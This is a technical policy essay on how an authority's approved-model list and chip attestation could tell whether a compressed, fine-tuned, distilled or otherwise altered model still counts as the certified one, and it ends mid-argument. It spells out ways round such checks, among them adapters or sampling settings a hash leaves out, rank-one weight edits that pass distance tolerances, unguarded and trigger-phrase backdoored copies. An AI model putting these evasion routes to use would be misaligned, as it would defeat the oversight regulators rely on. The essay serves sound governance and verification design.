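# When a Modified AI Model Still Counts as the Certified One

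## What a check on approved models has to decide

An approved-model list is a proposed way to govern AI. A public authority would test AI models and list the ones it accepts, and specialised AI chips would run only those. Nobody operates such a system yet, but policy papers describe it and current chips have some of the security features it would use. It would need a rule for deciding whether the model a chip is about to run is the one the authority tested. That would be easy if models stayed as their developers released them, but users compress them, retrain them for particular jobs and copy their abilities into smaller models. Each of these operations produces a file that no authority has examined.

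### Weights, tokens and probabilities

The models at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text. Each is a neural network, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, most of which are multiplications by large tables of numbers called weights. A mid-sized model has billions of weights. Training sets them by repeatedly adjusting each one so that the network gets better at predicting text. Anyone who has the weights and the sequence of operations has the model.

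The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. A typical vocabulary has about a hundred thousand tokens. For any text x, the network calculates the probability p(y | x) that each token y in the vocabulary comes next. After "This contract is governed by the laws of", the probability might be 0.2 for "England", 0.1 for "the" and almost 0 for "banana". Ordinary software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A few settings outside the weights also affect the choice, such as how strongly to favour the most likely token.

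A model's behaviour depends on its weights, its tokenizer and its settings. Here, the certified model means all three exactly as the authority tested and approved them. A candidate is any model whose status as the certified one is still undecided.

### How people change a finished model

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes 48 techniques for changing an existing model and sorts them by what changes, why, with what data, for how long, in how much of the model, and in what type of model. Five kinds of change matter most for an approved-model list.

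Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and much smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, usually by a little, but does not change the number or arrangement of the weights. Afdideh and colleagues complain that people also use the term for training that changes only some layers, or only a small part added to the model.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most common way to add such a part. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For an m × n weight table W, the new weights are W + BA, where B is an m × r table and A is an r × n table. The rank r is often between 8 and 64. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the table's 16.8 million, and it acts along at most 16 of 4,096 directions. A user can keep the correction in a separate file or add it into W, which may change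 almost every number in the table.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit version allows each weight only 16 levels, usually with a scale factor for each small block of weights, so nearly every weight changes when rounded to the closest level. The file shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size.

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole units of the network. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, on the theory that they matter least, and leaves the rest unchanged.

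Distillation trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, until it gives similar answers. The student is usually smaller, and its weights do not correspond to the teacher's. Afdideh and colleagues therefore class distillation as training a new model, separate from techniques that update or compress an old one.

The 48 techniques in Afdideh and colleagues' taxonomy include several that leave the weights unchanged, such as giving the model extra documents to read or altering its intermediate results while it runs. A check of the weights alone would miss all of these. The taxonomy also does not determine whether a change calls for a new certificate. Afdideh and colleagues treat that as a separate decision that depends on the model's purpose, its risks and the applicable rules.

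### Chips that run only what an authority has approved

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the fullest description of the hardware side. It surveys ways for one country to check that another is keeping an AI agreement, and three of these come close to an approved-model list.

Under "software and firmware restrictions", the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) permits only approved functions. One of their examples is a chip that trains only models approved by an international authority. "Workload approval" is finer-grained, because a verifier signs each job in advance and the chip runs it only if the signature is valid. They give both mechanisms medium feasibility and two to five years of development, and warn that a verifier may struggle to judge jobs without substantial access to the developer's algorithms.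 In the third mechanism, an authority certifies an operation such as "Inference on the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server" and issues the exact code for it, and chips run nothing else. (Inference means running a trained model, and Llama is Meta's family of models with downloadable weights.) The certified model would still need to be defined, since "the Llama 70B model" could mean Meta's original file or any of its many compressed and fine-tuned descendants.

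Scher and Thiergart face the same problem when they ask how a country could be sure that the model its inspectors evaluated is the one the other side deploys. They propose hashing the weights and code on both occasions and comparing the hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. They rate this as feasible within one to four years. They also note that developers often alter a model between outside testing and release, so they suggest a tamper-proof record of changes. This could answer the looser question of whether one model is a derivative of another with only a small number of changes, though they do not say how small.

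*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and uses "authorization" as the heading for any policy that approves in advance what a chip may run. In its table, six of the eight include some form of authorization: licences delivered through firmware, approval of training runs before they start, identity checks on cloud customers, or licences for developers and users. A list of approved models has no row of its own and is better seen as one specific form of authorization, suited to agreements that freeze progress but keep existing AI in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement of this type, led by the United States and China. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips. Controls built into the chips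 would come later, on the reasoning that finer control lets more harmless uses continue.

### How ready the hardware is

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that some versions of two technologies such a check could use are already common because customers want them for cybersecurity: secure boot, which lets a chip start only with firmware its maker has signed, and "confidential computing", which shields a running job from the rest of the machine. They still expect states to be able to get around checks built into chips until there is substantial further research. They also urge caution about any verification tool that doubles as an enforcement tool, as an approved-model list would, and suggest that several parties should have to agree before anyone uses it to enforce a rule.

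The most systematic recent assessment, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Remote attestation, explained below, is "near-term" if it builds on the commercial features of current chips, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation that could withstand a hostile state in possession of the chip is one step lower, at "requires R&D", as are licences enforced by the hardware and off-switches inside the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and a further four years for the new chips to become widespread.

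Most of these assessments cite tampering as an obstacle. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), current protected areas on processors offer some security but were not designed to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists physical tampering and the privacy of chip owners as open research problems. Ansari thinks perfect protection is the wrong standard, and would settle for making evasion cost companies and criminals more than compliance, and making evasion by states detectable afterwards. Older chips are a further gap. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude chips without built-in security, and leave open whether outside monitoring devices could cover every such case.

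Commercial and legislative attention is on the simpler matter of where chips are. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology for tracking the location of advanced chips, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track them. Neither measure concerns which model a chip runs.

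### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is running, which a distant party can check. It takes four steps.

1. The manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip and issues a certificate that vouches for it.
2. As the machine starts, protected parts of the hardware take hashes of the firmware and software that load. The same can be done for the model's weights and the code that runs them.
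3. The chip signs these measurements with its secret key and sends them off. Because the key never leaves the protected hardware, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes, the recipient need not trust the computer that the chip sits in.
4. The recipient confirms that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, then compares the hashes with those on its own list.

If everything matches, the recipient has evidence that a genuine chip started with the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on how well the vendor built the protected area, how up to date the reference list is, and how much one trusts the vendor. Some variations are specific to models. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a scheme with a separate signed token for details of the model.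 *AttestLLM* (2025), a research system for language models on users' own devices, repeatedly checks a few randomly chosen layers while the model is running, so someone who swaps the weights after start-up risks being caught.

All this can establish which bytes a chip has loaded, but someone still has to decide whether those bytes count as the certified model. If the rule requires an identical hash, the decision is automatic, though what the hash should cover is a separate question. Any looser rule requires a judgement about how much difference to allow.

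### Two errors and two kinds of modifier

Call the certified model C and a candidate M. The authority has in mind a set of candidates that it would be content to see running under C's certificate. The check has no direct access to that set. It can only calculate some measure of difference, d(C, M), and accept the candidate if the result is no greater than a tolerance, τ. (A yes-or-no test, such as whether two files are identical, fits the scheme too, with a difference of 0 or 1.)

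The check makes a false acceptance when it passes a candidate that differs in a way that matters, and a false rejection when it refuses one that does not. Raising τ gives fewer false rejections but more false acceptances. A value of τ that avoids both errors exists only if the measure places every acceptable candidate closer to C than every unacceptable one.

The harm an error does depends on who changed the model. Honest users compress or retrain a model for reasons unrelated to the check, so what matters is how often the check is wrong. If it wrongly refuses 2% of 10,000 harmless copies, 200 people must apply for a certificate or do without the model. An adversary knows the measure and the tolerance τ, and searches for a copy that does what they want and still scores below τ. A low average error rate doesn't protect against this, because the adversary needs only one success. Weights are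 easy to copy, and a model that passes on one chip will pass on every chip that applies the same rule.

This adversary does not need to tamper with the hardware. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors, well-funded groups outside government, and states, and treats the hardest physical attacks as possible only for states. All three could exploit a weak definition of sameness, because a model that should fail the check could pass even when the chip works correctly and measures the model accurately.

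### Eight test copies

Suppose the certified model is a general-purpose assistant that has 16-bit weights and declines to help with serious crimes. Eight altered copies of it can serve as a test for any proposed definition of "the same model".

1. The re-saved copy holds exactly the same numbers in another file format. People make such copies whenever a piece of software expects a different layout. An authority would want to accept it, and the only dispute is over paperwork: some would have the operator register the new file, so that chips can go on comparing hashes.

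2. The renumbered copy has its internal units in a different order. The units in a layer of a neural network have no natural sequence, so anyone can swap two of them, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight tables on either side, and the network will calculate the same thing apart from rounding. It deserves acceptance on the merits. An official might reasonably ask why anyone had bothered, but rearranging weights has respectable uses. AttestLLM, for one, shuffles them in storage to make tampering harder.

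3. The 4-bit copy is the certified model after quantization to four bits per weight, which lets it run on cheaper machines. Most authorities would probably want to let it through, since a rule against compressed copies would block a great deal of ordinary use. The objection is that rounding disturbs all the weights, including whichever ones produce the refusals, and that the authority's tests covered only the 16-bit original. One compromise is for the developer to publish an official 4-bit copy and for the authority to test that as well.

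4. In the pruned copy, a share of the smallest weights is zero. Here the answer turns on the share. With a light cut, the case resembles the 4-bit copy. A heavy cut may leave a model that can barely write a sentence, and opinions would then divide over what a certificate is for. As a limit on danger, it could cover a damaged model without any harm. As a promise to users that the model performs as it did in the tests, it could not.

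5. The specialised copy has had fine-tuning for legal translation. It is better than the original at one harmless job and perhaps slightly worse at others. This may be the most contested of the eight. Businesses make copies like this all the time and would regard a full re-test as absurd. A cautious evaluator would answer that the training on contracts did nothing to preserve the refusals, and that nobody knows whether they survived until somebody looks. I would expect many authorities to settle on conditional acceptance, with a short re-test.

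6. The unguarded copy has had fine-tuning so that it no longer refuses. An authority that approved the model because it declines dangerous requests would want to reject this copy. The counter-argument rests on the difference between capability, what a model can do when pushed, and propensity, what it tends to do unpushed. If the authority pushed the original as hard as it could and found nothing dangerous, then removing the refusals reveals nothing new, and the copy is no worse than what the authority has already approved. How far to trust that argument depends on how thorough the pushing was.

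7. The trigger copy behaves like the certified model on every input, except that one secret phrase switches it to some other behaviour of its maker's choosing. Almost everyone would want it off the list. The exception that people might argue for is a harmless trigger, such as a phrase with a fixed, odd reply that an owner plants in order to prove later that the model is theirs.

8. The student copy is a smaller network that someone trained on the certified model's outputs. None of its weights come from the original. The natural position is that it is a new model and needs its own certificate, because the authority tested a different network. Against that, a student that answers as its teacher does, and can do no more, seems to pose no greater danger, and a rule that admits the 4-bit copy for behaving like the original would need a reason to treat the student differently.

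## The same file and the same function

The strictest rule an authority could adopt counts a candidate as the certified model only if its file matches the tested file bit for bit. Slides from DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates, apply this rule to hospitals, where a regulator knows that only the cleared model runs if the hash in the attestation equals the hash of the cleared version. A different rule ignores the file and requires the two models to calculate the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. A model can satisfy either rule without satisfying the other, because two files with no weight in common can calculate the same function, and one file of weights can behave differently under different settings.

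### Comparing hashes

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. If H stands for the hash, the rule accepts M when H(M) = H(C) and refuses it otherwise. Nobody has found a practical way to construct a second file with a given SHA-256 hash, which an adversary would need to do to get different weights accepted.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that works this way. It runs language models inside protected hardware so that parties who distrust each other can ask questions about pooled private data. When the system starts, software in the protected area computes one SHA-256 hash over all the weights, including a small LoRA adapter. The system then signs the hash together with a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. The system hashes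 the weights only once, and the signed record of each later answer refers to that hash.

The signature proves that the protected area reported this hash, but ordinary software calculated it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains why a verifier can believe the result. The hardware measures the server program, which is open source, so anyone can read it to confirm that it hashes the weights it loads. An auditor's certificate then links the hash to test results, such as a score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. An entry on an approved-model list would similarly record the results obtained by weights with a given hash.

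With a single hash, a chip must read the whole file before it can confirm any part of it. This is awkward for very large files, such as a 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. A tree of hashes (a Merkle tree) avoids this problem. The software cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. Any change to any block changes the root. To check one block, the chip needs only that block and the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root. For a 140-gigabyte file in 4-kilobyte blocks, that is about 25 hashes.

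Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in protected hardware, uses such a tree. It packs the weights and their configuration into a read-only disk image, builds the tree over the image, and places the root in the command line that starts the operating system. The processor measures that command line, so the attestation covers every weight. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the operating system checks each read from the disk against the tree, so a block swapped after start-up fails the check when it is next read. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses trees so that a developer who changes part of a model has to rehash only that part. It also moves the hashing onto the graphics chips, because current signing tools send the weights through the main processor, which interrupts the fast direct transfer between chips.

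If a program hashes a file, finds that it matches, and then opens the file again to load it, anyone who can write to the disk may have replaced the file in the meantime. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, avoid this by building the model from the same bytes in memory that they hashed. They compared the two methods on a writable disk, replacing files before and after the check. A read-only disk image also prevents this kind of replacement.

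### What a matching hash leaves open

The system that Li and colleagues built serves a public base model with a private LoRA adapter, and they write its output as

y = Generate(W₀, ΔW, x; θ).

Here W₀ is the base weights, ΔW the adapter's correction to them, x the input, and θ everything else: the tokenizer, the arithmetic precision and the rules for choosing tokens. A hash of W₀ stays the same when ΔW or θ changes.

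The adapter is the most serious omission. An operator can leave the certified file untouched and load an adapter next to it, and a check that hashes only the base weights will still report a match. The unguarded copy could run this way. Even hashing the adapter file may not be enough, because a separate multiplier sets how strongly the software applies the adapter's correction. In the system of Li and colleagues, ΔW = (α/r)BA with α = 32 and r = 16, so the software doubles the correction BA before adding it to the base weights. If someone sets that multiplier to zero, both files and their hashes stay the same, but the model that runs is the unadapted base model.

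A matching file hash also doesn't guarantee that the model runs at the file's precision. Common software can read a 16-bit file and round the weights to 4 bits while loading them. The file on disk then still has the certified hash, but the chip runs the 4-bit copy.

A different tokenizer turns the same text into different numbers, so the network answers a different question from the one the user typed. Li and colleagues therefore require approval of the tokenizer along with the public weights.

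The settings for choosing tokens matter too. The most common is the temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after some request, at T = 1, the model starts a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1. At T = 2 these values become √0.9 and √0.1, a ratio of three to one, so the model starts to answer one time in four.

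Most operators put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. Duddu and He include a hash of the system prompt in the signed record of each answer. For models that can operate other programs, *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends the signed record to cover which tools the model may use for a given task and which it did use.

All these gaps can be closed by measuring more. Li and colleagues start from a fixed program image and check every model file against a list of approved names and hashes. Their service has no command for changing the adapter's multiplier. With everything fixed, they ran 400 test dialogues through both the protected service and an ordinary run on the same virtual machine, and the output tokens were identical in all 400.

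An approved-model list could and should copy most of this, since the authority's tests also covered one tokenizer and one set of settings. The system prompt is harder to specify because every business writes its own, and no authority could list them all. The authority should probably fix the weights, tokenizer, adapters and precision exactly, allow a range of temperatures and any system prompt, and test the model across the range of temperatures and system prompts it allows.

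### What the file test does to the eight copies

All eight copies fail a hash check of the whole file, even the re-saved one. The authority can fix this for the re-saved copy by hashing the contents instead of the file. The software takes each weight table in a fixed order, hashes its name, dimensions, number format and values, then combines the results. A re-saved copy passes if the new format preserves all four. Some conversion programs rename tables or rearrange their rows, so the authority would also have to publish a translation for each common format.

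The repair doesn't help the other seven. The renumbered copy has the same numbers in different places, so its hash is different. The 4-bit copy fails as completely as the unguarded one, because a hash doesn't show how large a change is.

The authority can add more hashes to the list. This works well for a developer's official 4-bit copy, which needs only one more test and one more entry. It does not work for specialised copies, because each business that fine-tunes a model creates a file nobody else has. The file test makes almost no false acceptances, provided that it measures the adapters and settings as well as the weights, but it falsely rejects honest users' models nearly every time they change anything.

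### Different weights, same function

Under the second rule, f and g are the same model if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. For language models, this means that f and g give the same probability p(y | x) for every text x and every possible next token y.

A very small network shows how far the file and the function can diverge. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Each hidden unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by its incoming weights, and passes the sum u through the function ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which turns negative numbers into zero. The output adds the two results, multiplied by the outgoing weights:

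f(x) = 4 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 5 · ReLU(3x₁ + x₂).

For the input (3, 1), the units give 1 and 10, and the output is 4 + 50 = 54.

Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, only reorders the two terms in the sum. Doubling one unit's incoming weights from (1, −2) to (2, −4) doubles the number fed into its ReLU, and so doubles the ReLU's output. Halving that unit's outgoing weight from 4 to 2 cancels this exactly for every input.

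| Version | Unit A, incoming | Unit B, incoming | Outgoing | Output for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −2 | 3, 1 | 4, 5 | 54 |
| Swapped | 3, 1 | 1, −2 | 5, 4 | 54 |
| Swapped and rescaled | 3, 1 | 2, −4 | 5, 2 | 54 |

All six weights in the last row differ from those in the same positions in the first row, and the hash is different too, but both rows give the same output for every input.

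A layer of n units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), all of which calculate the same function. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and for 4,096 units the number of orderings has about 13,000 digits. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. On real chips, reordered models can give slightly different outputs, because computers round each sum and adding the same terms in another order can change the last digits. Even an unchanged model can vary slightly between runs for this reason.

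Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, investigated whether any changes besides reordering and rescaling units leave a network's function the same. They consider networks with a single output and at least two units in each hidden layer, in which no layer is wider than the one before it. For every such architecture, they construct one network and prove that almost any other network with the same architecture and function can be turned into it by reordering and rescaling units. The proof relies on a ReLU network's function being made of flat pieces. The creases between these pieces are where hidden units switch on, so their positions determine each unit's incoming weights up to scale.

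The theorem guarantees one such network for each shape, but not every network behaves this way. For example, if a unit never switches on for any permitted input, its outgoing weights can be set to anything without changing the function. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) calls function-preserving changes other than reordering and rescaling "hidden symmetries", and cites work suggesting that many kinds exist, depending on the weights. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) counts the independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function, and this count also depends on the weights. In the two-unit network it is at least two out of six, since each unit can be rescaled separately.

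These results suggest a test that takes little compute. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two networks with the same function must have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling. Where these conditions hold, one can check whether two networks have the same function without running them, by rescaling every unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, sorting the units by a fixed rule, and comparing the weights. In the example, the weights (1, −2) with outgoing weight 4 and the weights (2, −4) with outgoing weight 2 both become (0.447, −0.894) with outgoing weight 8.94. Networks that match compute the same function, up to rounding. Where the conditions fail, networks that do not match may still compute the same function because of a hidden symmetry.

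Such a test would admit the renumbered copy, but the ReLU theorems would not be enough for a version that covers language models. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, for which doubling the input does not double the output. Their attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, also have their own symmetries, because multiplying one weight table by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. The test would also not help with any copy whose function has changed, even slightly.

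### Equivalence with a margin

Researchers who compress networks for safety-critical equipment want a proof that the compressed network behaves like the original. Exact equality is too strict a requirement, so they use weaker definitions of equivalence over a chosen set of inputs X.

- Two networks are ε-equivalent if ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. The bars stand for a measure of the size of the difference, for example the largest gap in any single output.
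- They are Top-1 equivalent if the highest output is the same one for every x in X. For two language models this means the same most likely next token after every text, and so the same reply from software that always picks the most likely token.

Neither definition implies the other. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the probabilities differ by only 0.02 but the most likely token changes. If the first model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the most likely token is the same but the probabilities differ by 0.3. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found real cases of networks that were ε-equivalent but not Top-1 equivalent over the same inputs.

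Both definitions are attractive here because they cover every input in X. A proof of ε-equivalence rules out rare exceptions that an average over test prompts can miss.

### Why the check is hard

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. If two networks differ by ε or more on some input, anyone who has that input can confirm the difference by running both networks on it. Finding the input is hard because the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, and no one has found one in decades of trying. Proving that no such input exists is the complementary problem, which is called coNP-complete.

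The proof starts from a problem that other researchers had already shown to be hard, which is deciding whether any input to a network N makes its output meet a given list of linear conditions.

1. Let the first network be N itself.
2. Let the second be N with some extra units that encode the conditions. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues arrange these units so that the two networks fail to be ε-equivalent exactly when some input meets the conditions.
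3. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the two networks are ε-equivalent could therefore quickly solve the original hard problem.

The later paper, by Teuber, Kern and colleagues, proves the same result for Top-1 equivalence. A change in the top-ranked class involves strict inequalities, so they first show that the original problem stays hard when all its conditions are strict.

The second network in this proof resembles the trigger copy. It is the original plus a small addition that may change the output on a few special inputs, and the hard part is finding out whether any such inputs exist.

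A result of this kind concerns the worst case, and many pairs of networks are much easier to compare. This helps somewhat with honest users, who don't design their copies to be difficult, but an adversary can choose a difficult copy.

### What verification tools can handle

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear formula. Verification tools avoid checking each one by calculating bounds that cover many combinations at once and, where those bounds are too loose, splitting the inputs into smaller regions.

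As an example of what an earlier tool could do, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues cite two networks that recognise digits in 64-pixel images and have 84 ReLU units between them. Teuber, Kern and colleagues built VeryDiff, which is much faster because it tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer instead of bounding each separately. They tested it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and digit recognition, comparing each with a pruned version. It proved ε-equivalence in 150 of the aircraft cases, against 121 for the best competing tool, and in 352 of the digit cases, against 175. The digit proofs cover small regions around given images. Teuber, Kern and colleagues say that proving Top-1 equivalence over large parts of the input space is typically impossible, since pruning always changes behaviour somewhere. Tracking the difference also did not help with Top-1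 equivalence.

Other work reports similar limits. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper limit for tools that verify the actual program, including its rounding. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to save work by reusing an original network's proof to check its compressed copy. Much of the proof carries over to quantized copies, but less carries over to pruned ones, where the search takes longer. Overall speed was still disappointing, which *MUC-G4* attributes largely to the general-purpose solver it uses.

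By comparison, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 80 layers with 28,672 units each in one type of sub-layer alone. These 2.3 million or so units are about 4,500 times the upper figure of 512, and the model recalculates them for every token. The set of inputs is also far larger than a region around an image. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. Better tools will raise the limit, but none of these methods comes close to proving that two large language models agree on every prompt.

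### What the function test does to the eight copies

If someone could run the test f(x) = g(x), it would sort the copies as follows, with the hash of the whole file shown for comparison.

| Copy | Same file? | Same function? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-saved | No | Yes |
| Renumbered | No | Yes, apart from rounding |
| 4-bit | No | No |
| Pruned | No | No, unless the missing weights had no effect |
| Specialised | No | No |
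| Unguarded | No, but yes if it is an adapter that the hash leaves out | No |
| Trigger | No, but yes if it is an adapter that the hash leaves out | No |
| Student | No | No |

The function test correctly accepts the renumbered copy and detects changes made in an adapter. But it rejects the 4-bit copy, which most authorities would want to accept. ε-equivalence could accept that copy if ε were large enough to cover the worst effect of rounding on any prompt, but nobody can calculate that effect for a language model. Top-1 equivalence would almost certainly reject the copy, because among so many possible prompts there are bound to be some where the original gives its top two tokens nearly equal probabilities, and a small rounding error changes which one ranks first.

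Teuber, Kern and colleagues propose a definition that allows for such near-ties. Under δ-Top-1 equivalence, the two networks must agree only where the original gives its top answer a probability of at least δ, for example 0.9. They proved this for 77 cases in a set of small networks that classify particle collisions, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose tool. Applied to language models, the definition would allow the 4-bit copy to differ on near-ties. It would also allow any difference on inputs where the original's top probability is below δ, and a secret phrase that is meaningless to the original may well be such an input. The definition could therefore count the trigger copy as equivalent, though that is the case where a guarantee over every input matters most.

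## Distance between the weights

The 4-bit copy fails both the file test and the function test because neither allows for small changes. A rule based on weight distance does. The authority subtracts the certified model's weight tables from the candidate's, reduces the difference to one number, and accepts the candidate if that number is within the tolerance. This takes little computing and needs no test prompts. It also sounds reasonable, since a model whose weights have barely changed might be expected to behave much as before.

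### Five measures of one change

Let W be a weight table in the certified model, W′ the same table in the candidate, and Δ = W′ − W the change. Five numbers describe Δ.

- The number of changed weights counts the entries of Δ that are not zero. It ignores how far each weight moved.
- The largest single change is the biggest entry of Δ, regardless of sign. It ignores how many other weights moved.
- The Frobenius norm, ‖Δ‖_F, is ordinary straight-line distance: square every entry, add up the squares and take the root. Dividing by ‖W‖_F gives the relative distance, a percentage that allows comparison between tables of different sizes.
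- The rank is the number of independent directions in which Δ acts. On an input x, the candidate's table gives W′x where the original gave Wx, so the difference is Δx. If Δ has rank one, Δx always points along the same line, whatever the input. The rank ignores the size of the change.
- The spectral norm, ‖Δ‖₂, is the greatest length that Δx can have for any input x of length 1. It measures the worst effect of the change on one layer.

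The Frobenius norm counts every weight equally. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) criticises the similar practice in learning theory of adding equal random noise to all the weights. This treats every weight as equally sensitive, though a network may react strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to others.

For a change of rank one, the Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. For a change of rank r, the Frobenius norm can be up to √r times the spectral norm. A change to a 4,096 × 4,096 table that acts along a single direction can therefore have a worst-case effect 64 times greater than a change with the same Frobenius norm that spreads evenly over all 4,096 directions.

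### A rounded table and an altered one

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its Frobenius norm is about 0.02 × 4,096, or 82.

A user rounds this table to 4 bits. The 16 levels cover four standard deviations on either side of zero, from −0.08 to 0.08, so they lie 0.01 apart. Each weight moves by at most 0.005, except for about a thousand that fall outside this range. The typical error is 0.01/√12 ≈ 0.0029, so the change has a Frobenius norm of 0.0029 × 4,096 ≈ 11.8, or 14% of the original table's.

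The spectral norm, which measures the worst effect on an input, is about twice the standard deviation times the square root of the width for a large square matrix of independent random numbers. *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (2019) uses a rule of this form for random noise in a network's layers. Here the rule gives a spectral norm of 2 × 0.0029 × 64 ≈ 0.37, compared with about 2.56 for W itself.

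An adversary instead adds Δ = 4uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. This change has rank one, and its Frobenius and spectral norms are both 4, about 5% of the table's norm. If u and v are spread evenly over their 4,096 entries, each weight changes by only 0.001. But when the input points along v, the change adds a vector of length 4 in the direction u to an original output of length about 1.3.

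| Measure | Rounded table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Nearly all | All |
| Largest single change | 0.005, outliers aside | 0.001 |
| Relative Frobenius distance | 14% | 5% |
| Rank of the change | 4,096 | 1 |
| Spectral norm of the change | 0.37 | 4 |
| Typical effect on a random input of length 1 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The harmless table is almost three times as far from the original as the altered one in Frobenius distance. Only the spectral norm correctly ranks the altered table as farther away. Random testing wouldn't help either, as the last row shows, because a random input in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to v, so the change acts on it at only 1/64 of its full strength. But the adversary can choose v to match the inputs that matter to them.

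A rank-one change can also use up the whole tolerance. If the authority allows a Frobenius distance of 11.8 so that the rounded table passes, a rank-one change of strength 11.8 passes too, and its worst effect is about 32 times that of rounding. If the authority instead limits each weight to a change of 0.005, a rank-one change can reach a strength of 0.005 × 4,096 ≈ 20, which is eight times the spectral norm of the original table.

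The example simplifies real quantization by using one scale for the whole table. With a separate scale for each group of 64 weights, the same arithmetic gives a relative distance of about 9%, since the largest of 64 random weights is usually within two and a half standard deviations. The example also assumes that rounding errors are unrelated to each other and to anything the model has learned. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tests this on two small chat models. It compares the real 4-bit model with versions whose errors have the same size but a shuffled or random pattern, and with a mirror version in which every error has the opposite sign. Because the errors are the same size, any difference in refusals between these versions would have to come from their pattern. None of the random versions worsened the model's general predictions by more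 than twice as much as real rounding did. The errors of different quantizers also point in quite different directions, so there is no single "4-bit change" that a check could look for.

### Putting the units in the same order

These comparisons assume that row 17 of one table corresponds to row 17 of the other, which isn't true of the renumbered copy. After a random shuffle of its rows, W is about as far from the original as an unrelated random table is. The distance is √2 × 82 ≈ 116, or 141% of W's norm. That is ten times the distance of the rounded table, even though the renumbered copy calculates the same function as the original.

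Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the effect of such a shuffle on one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Shuffling the block's 8,960 feed-forward units changed no output by more than about 0.00001. Wang also compared the block with its counterpart in the fine-tuned version of the model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two tables that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The shuffle lowered the similarity from about 1.000 to 0.002.

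A fair measure therefore has to take the smallest distance over all the rearrangements g that leave the function unchanged:

d(C, M) = min over g of ‖W_C − g(W_M)‖_F / ‖W_C‖_F.

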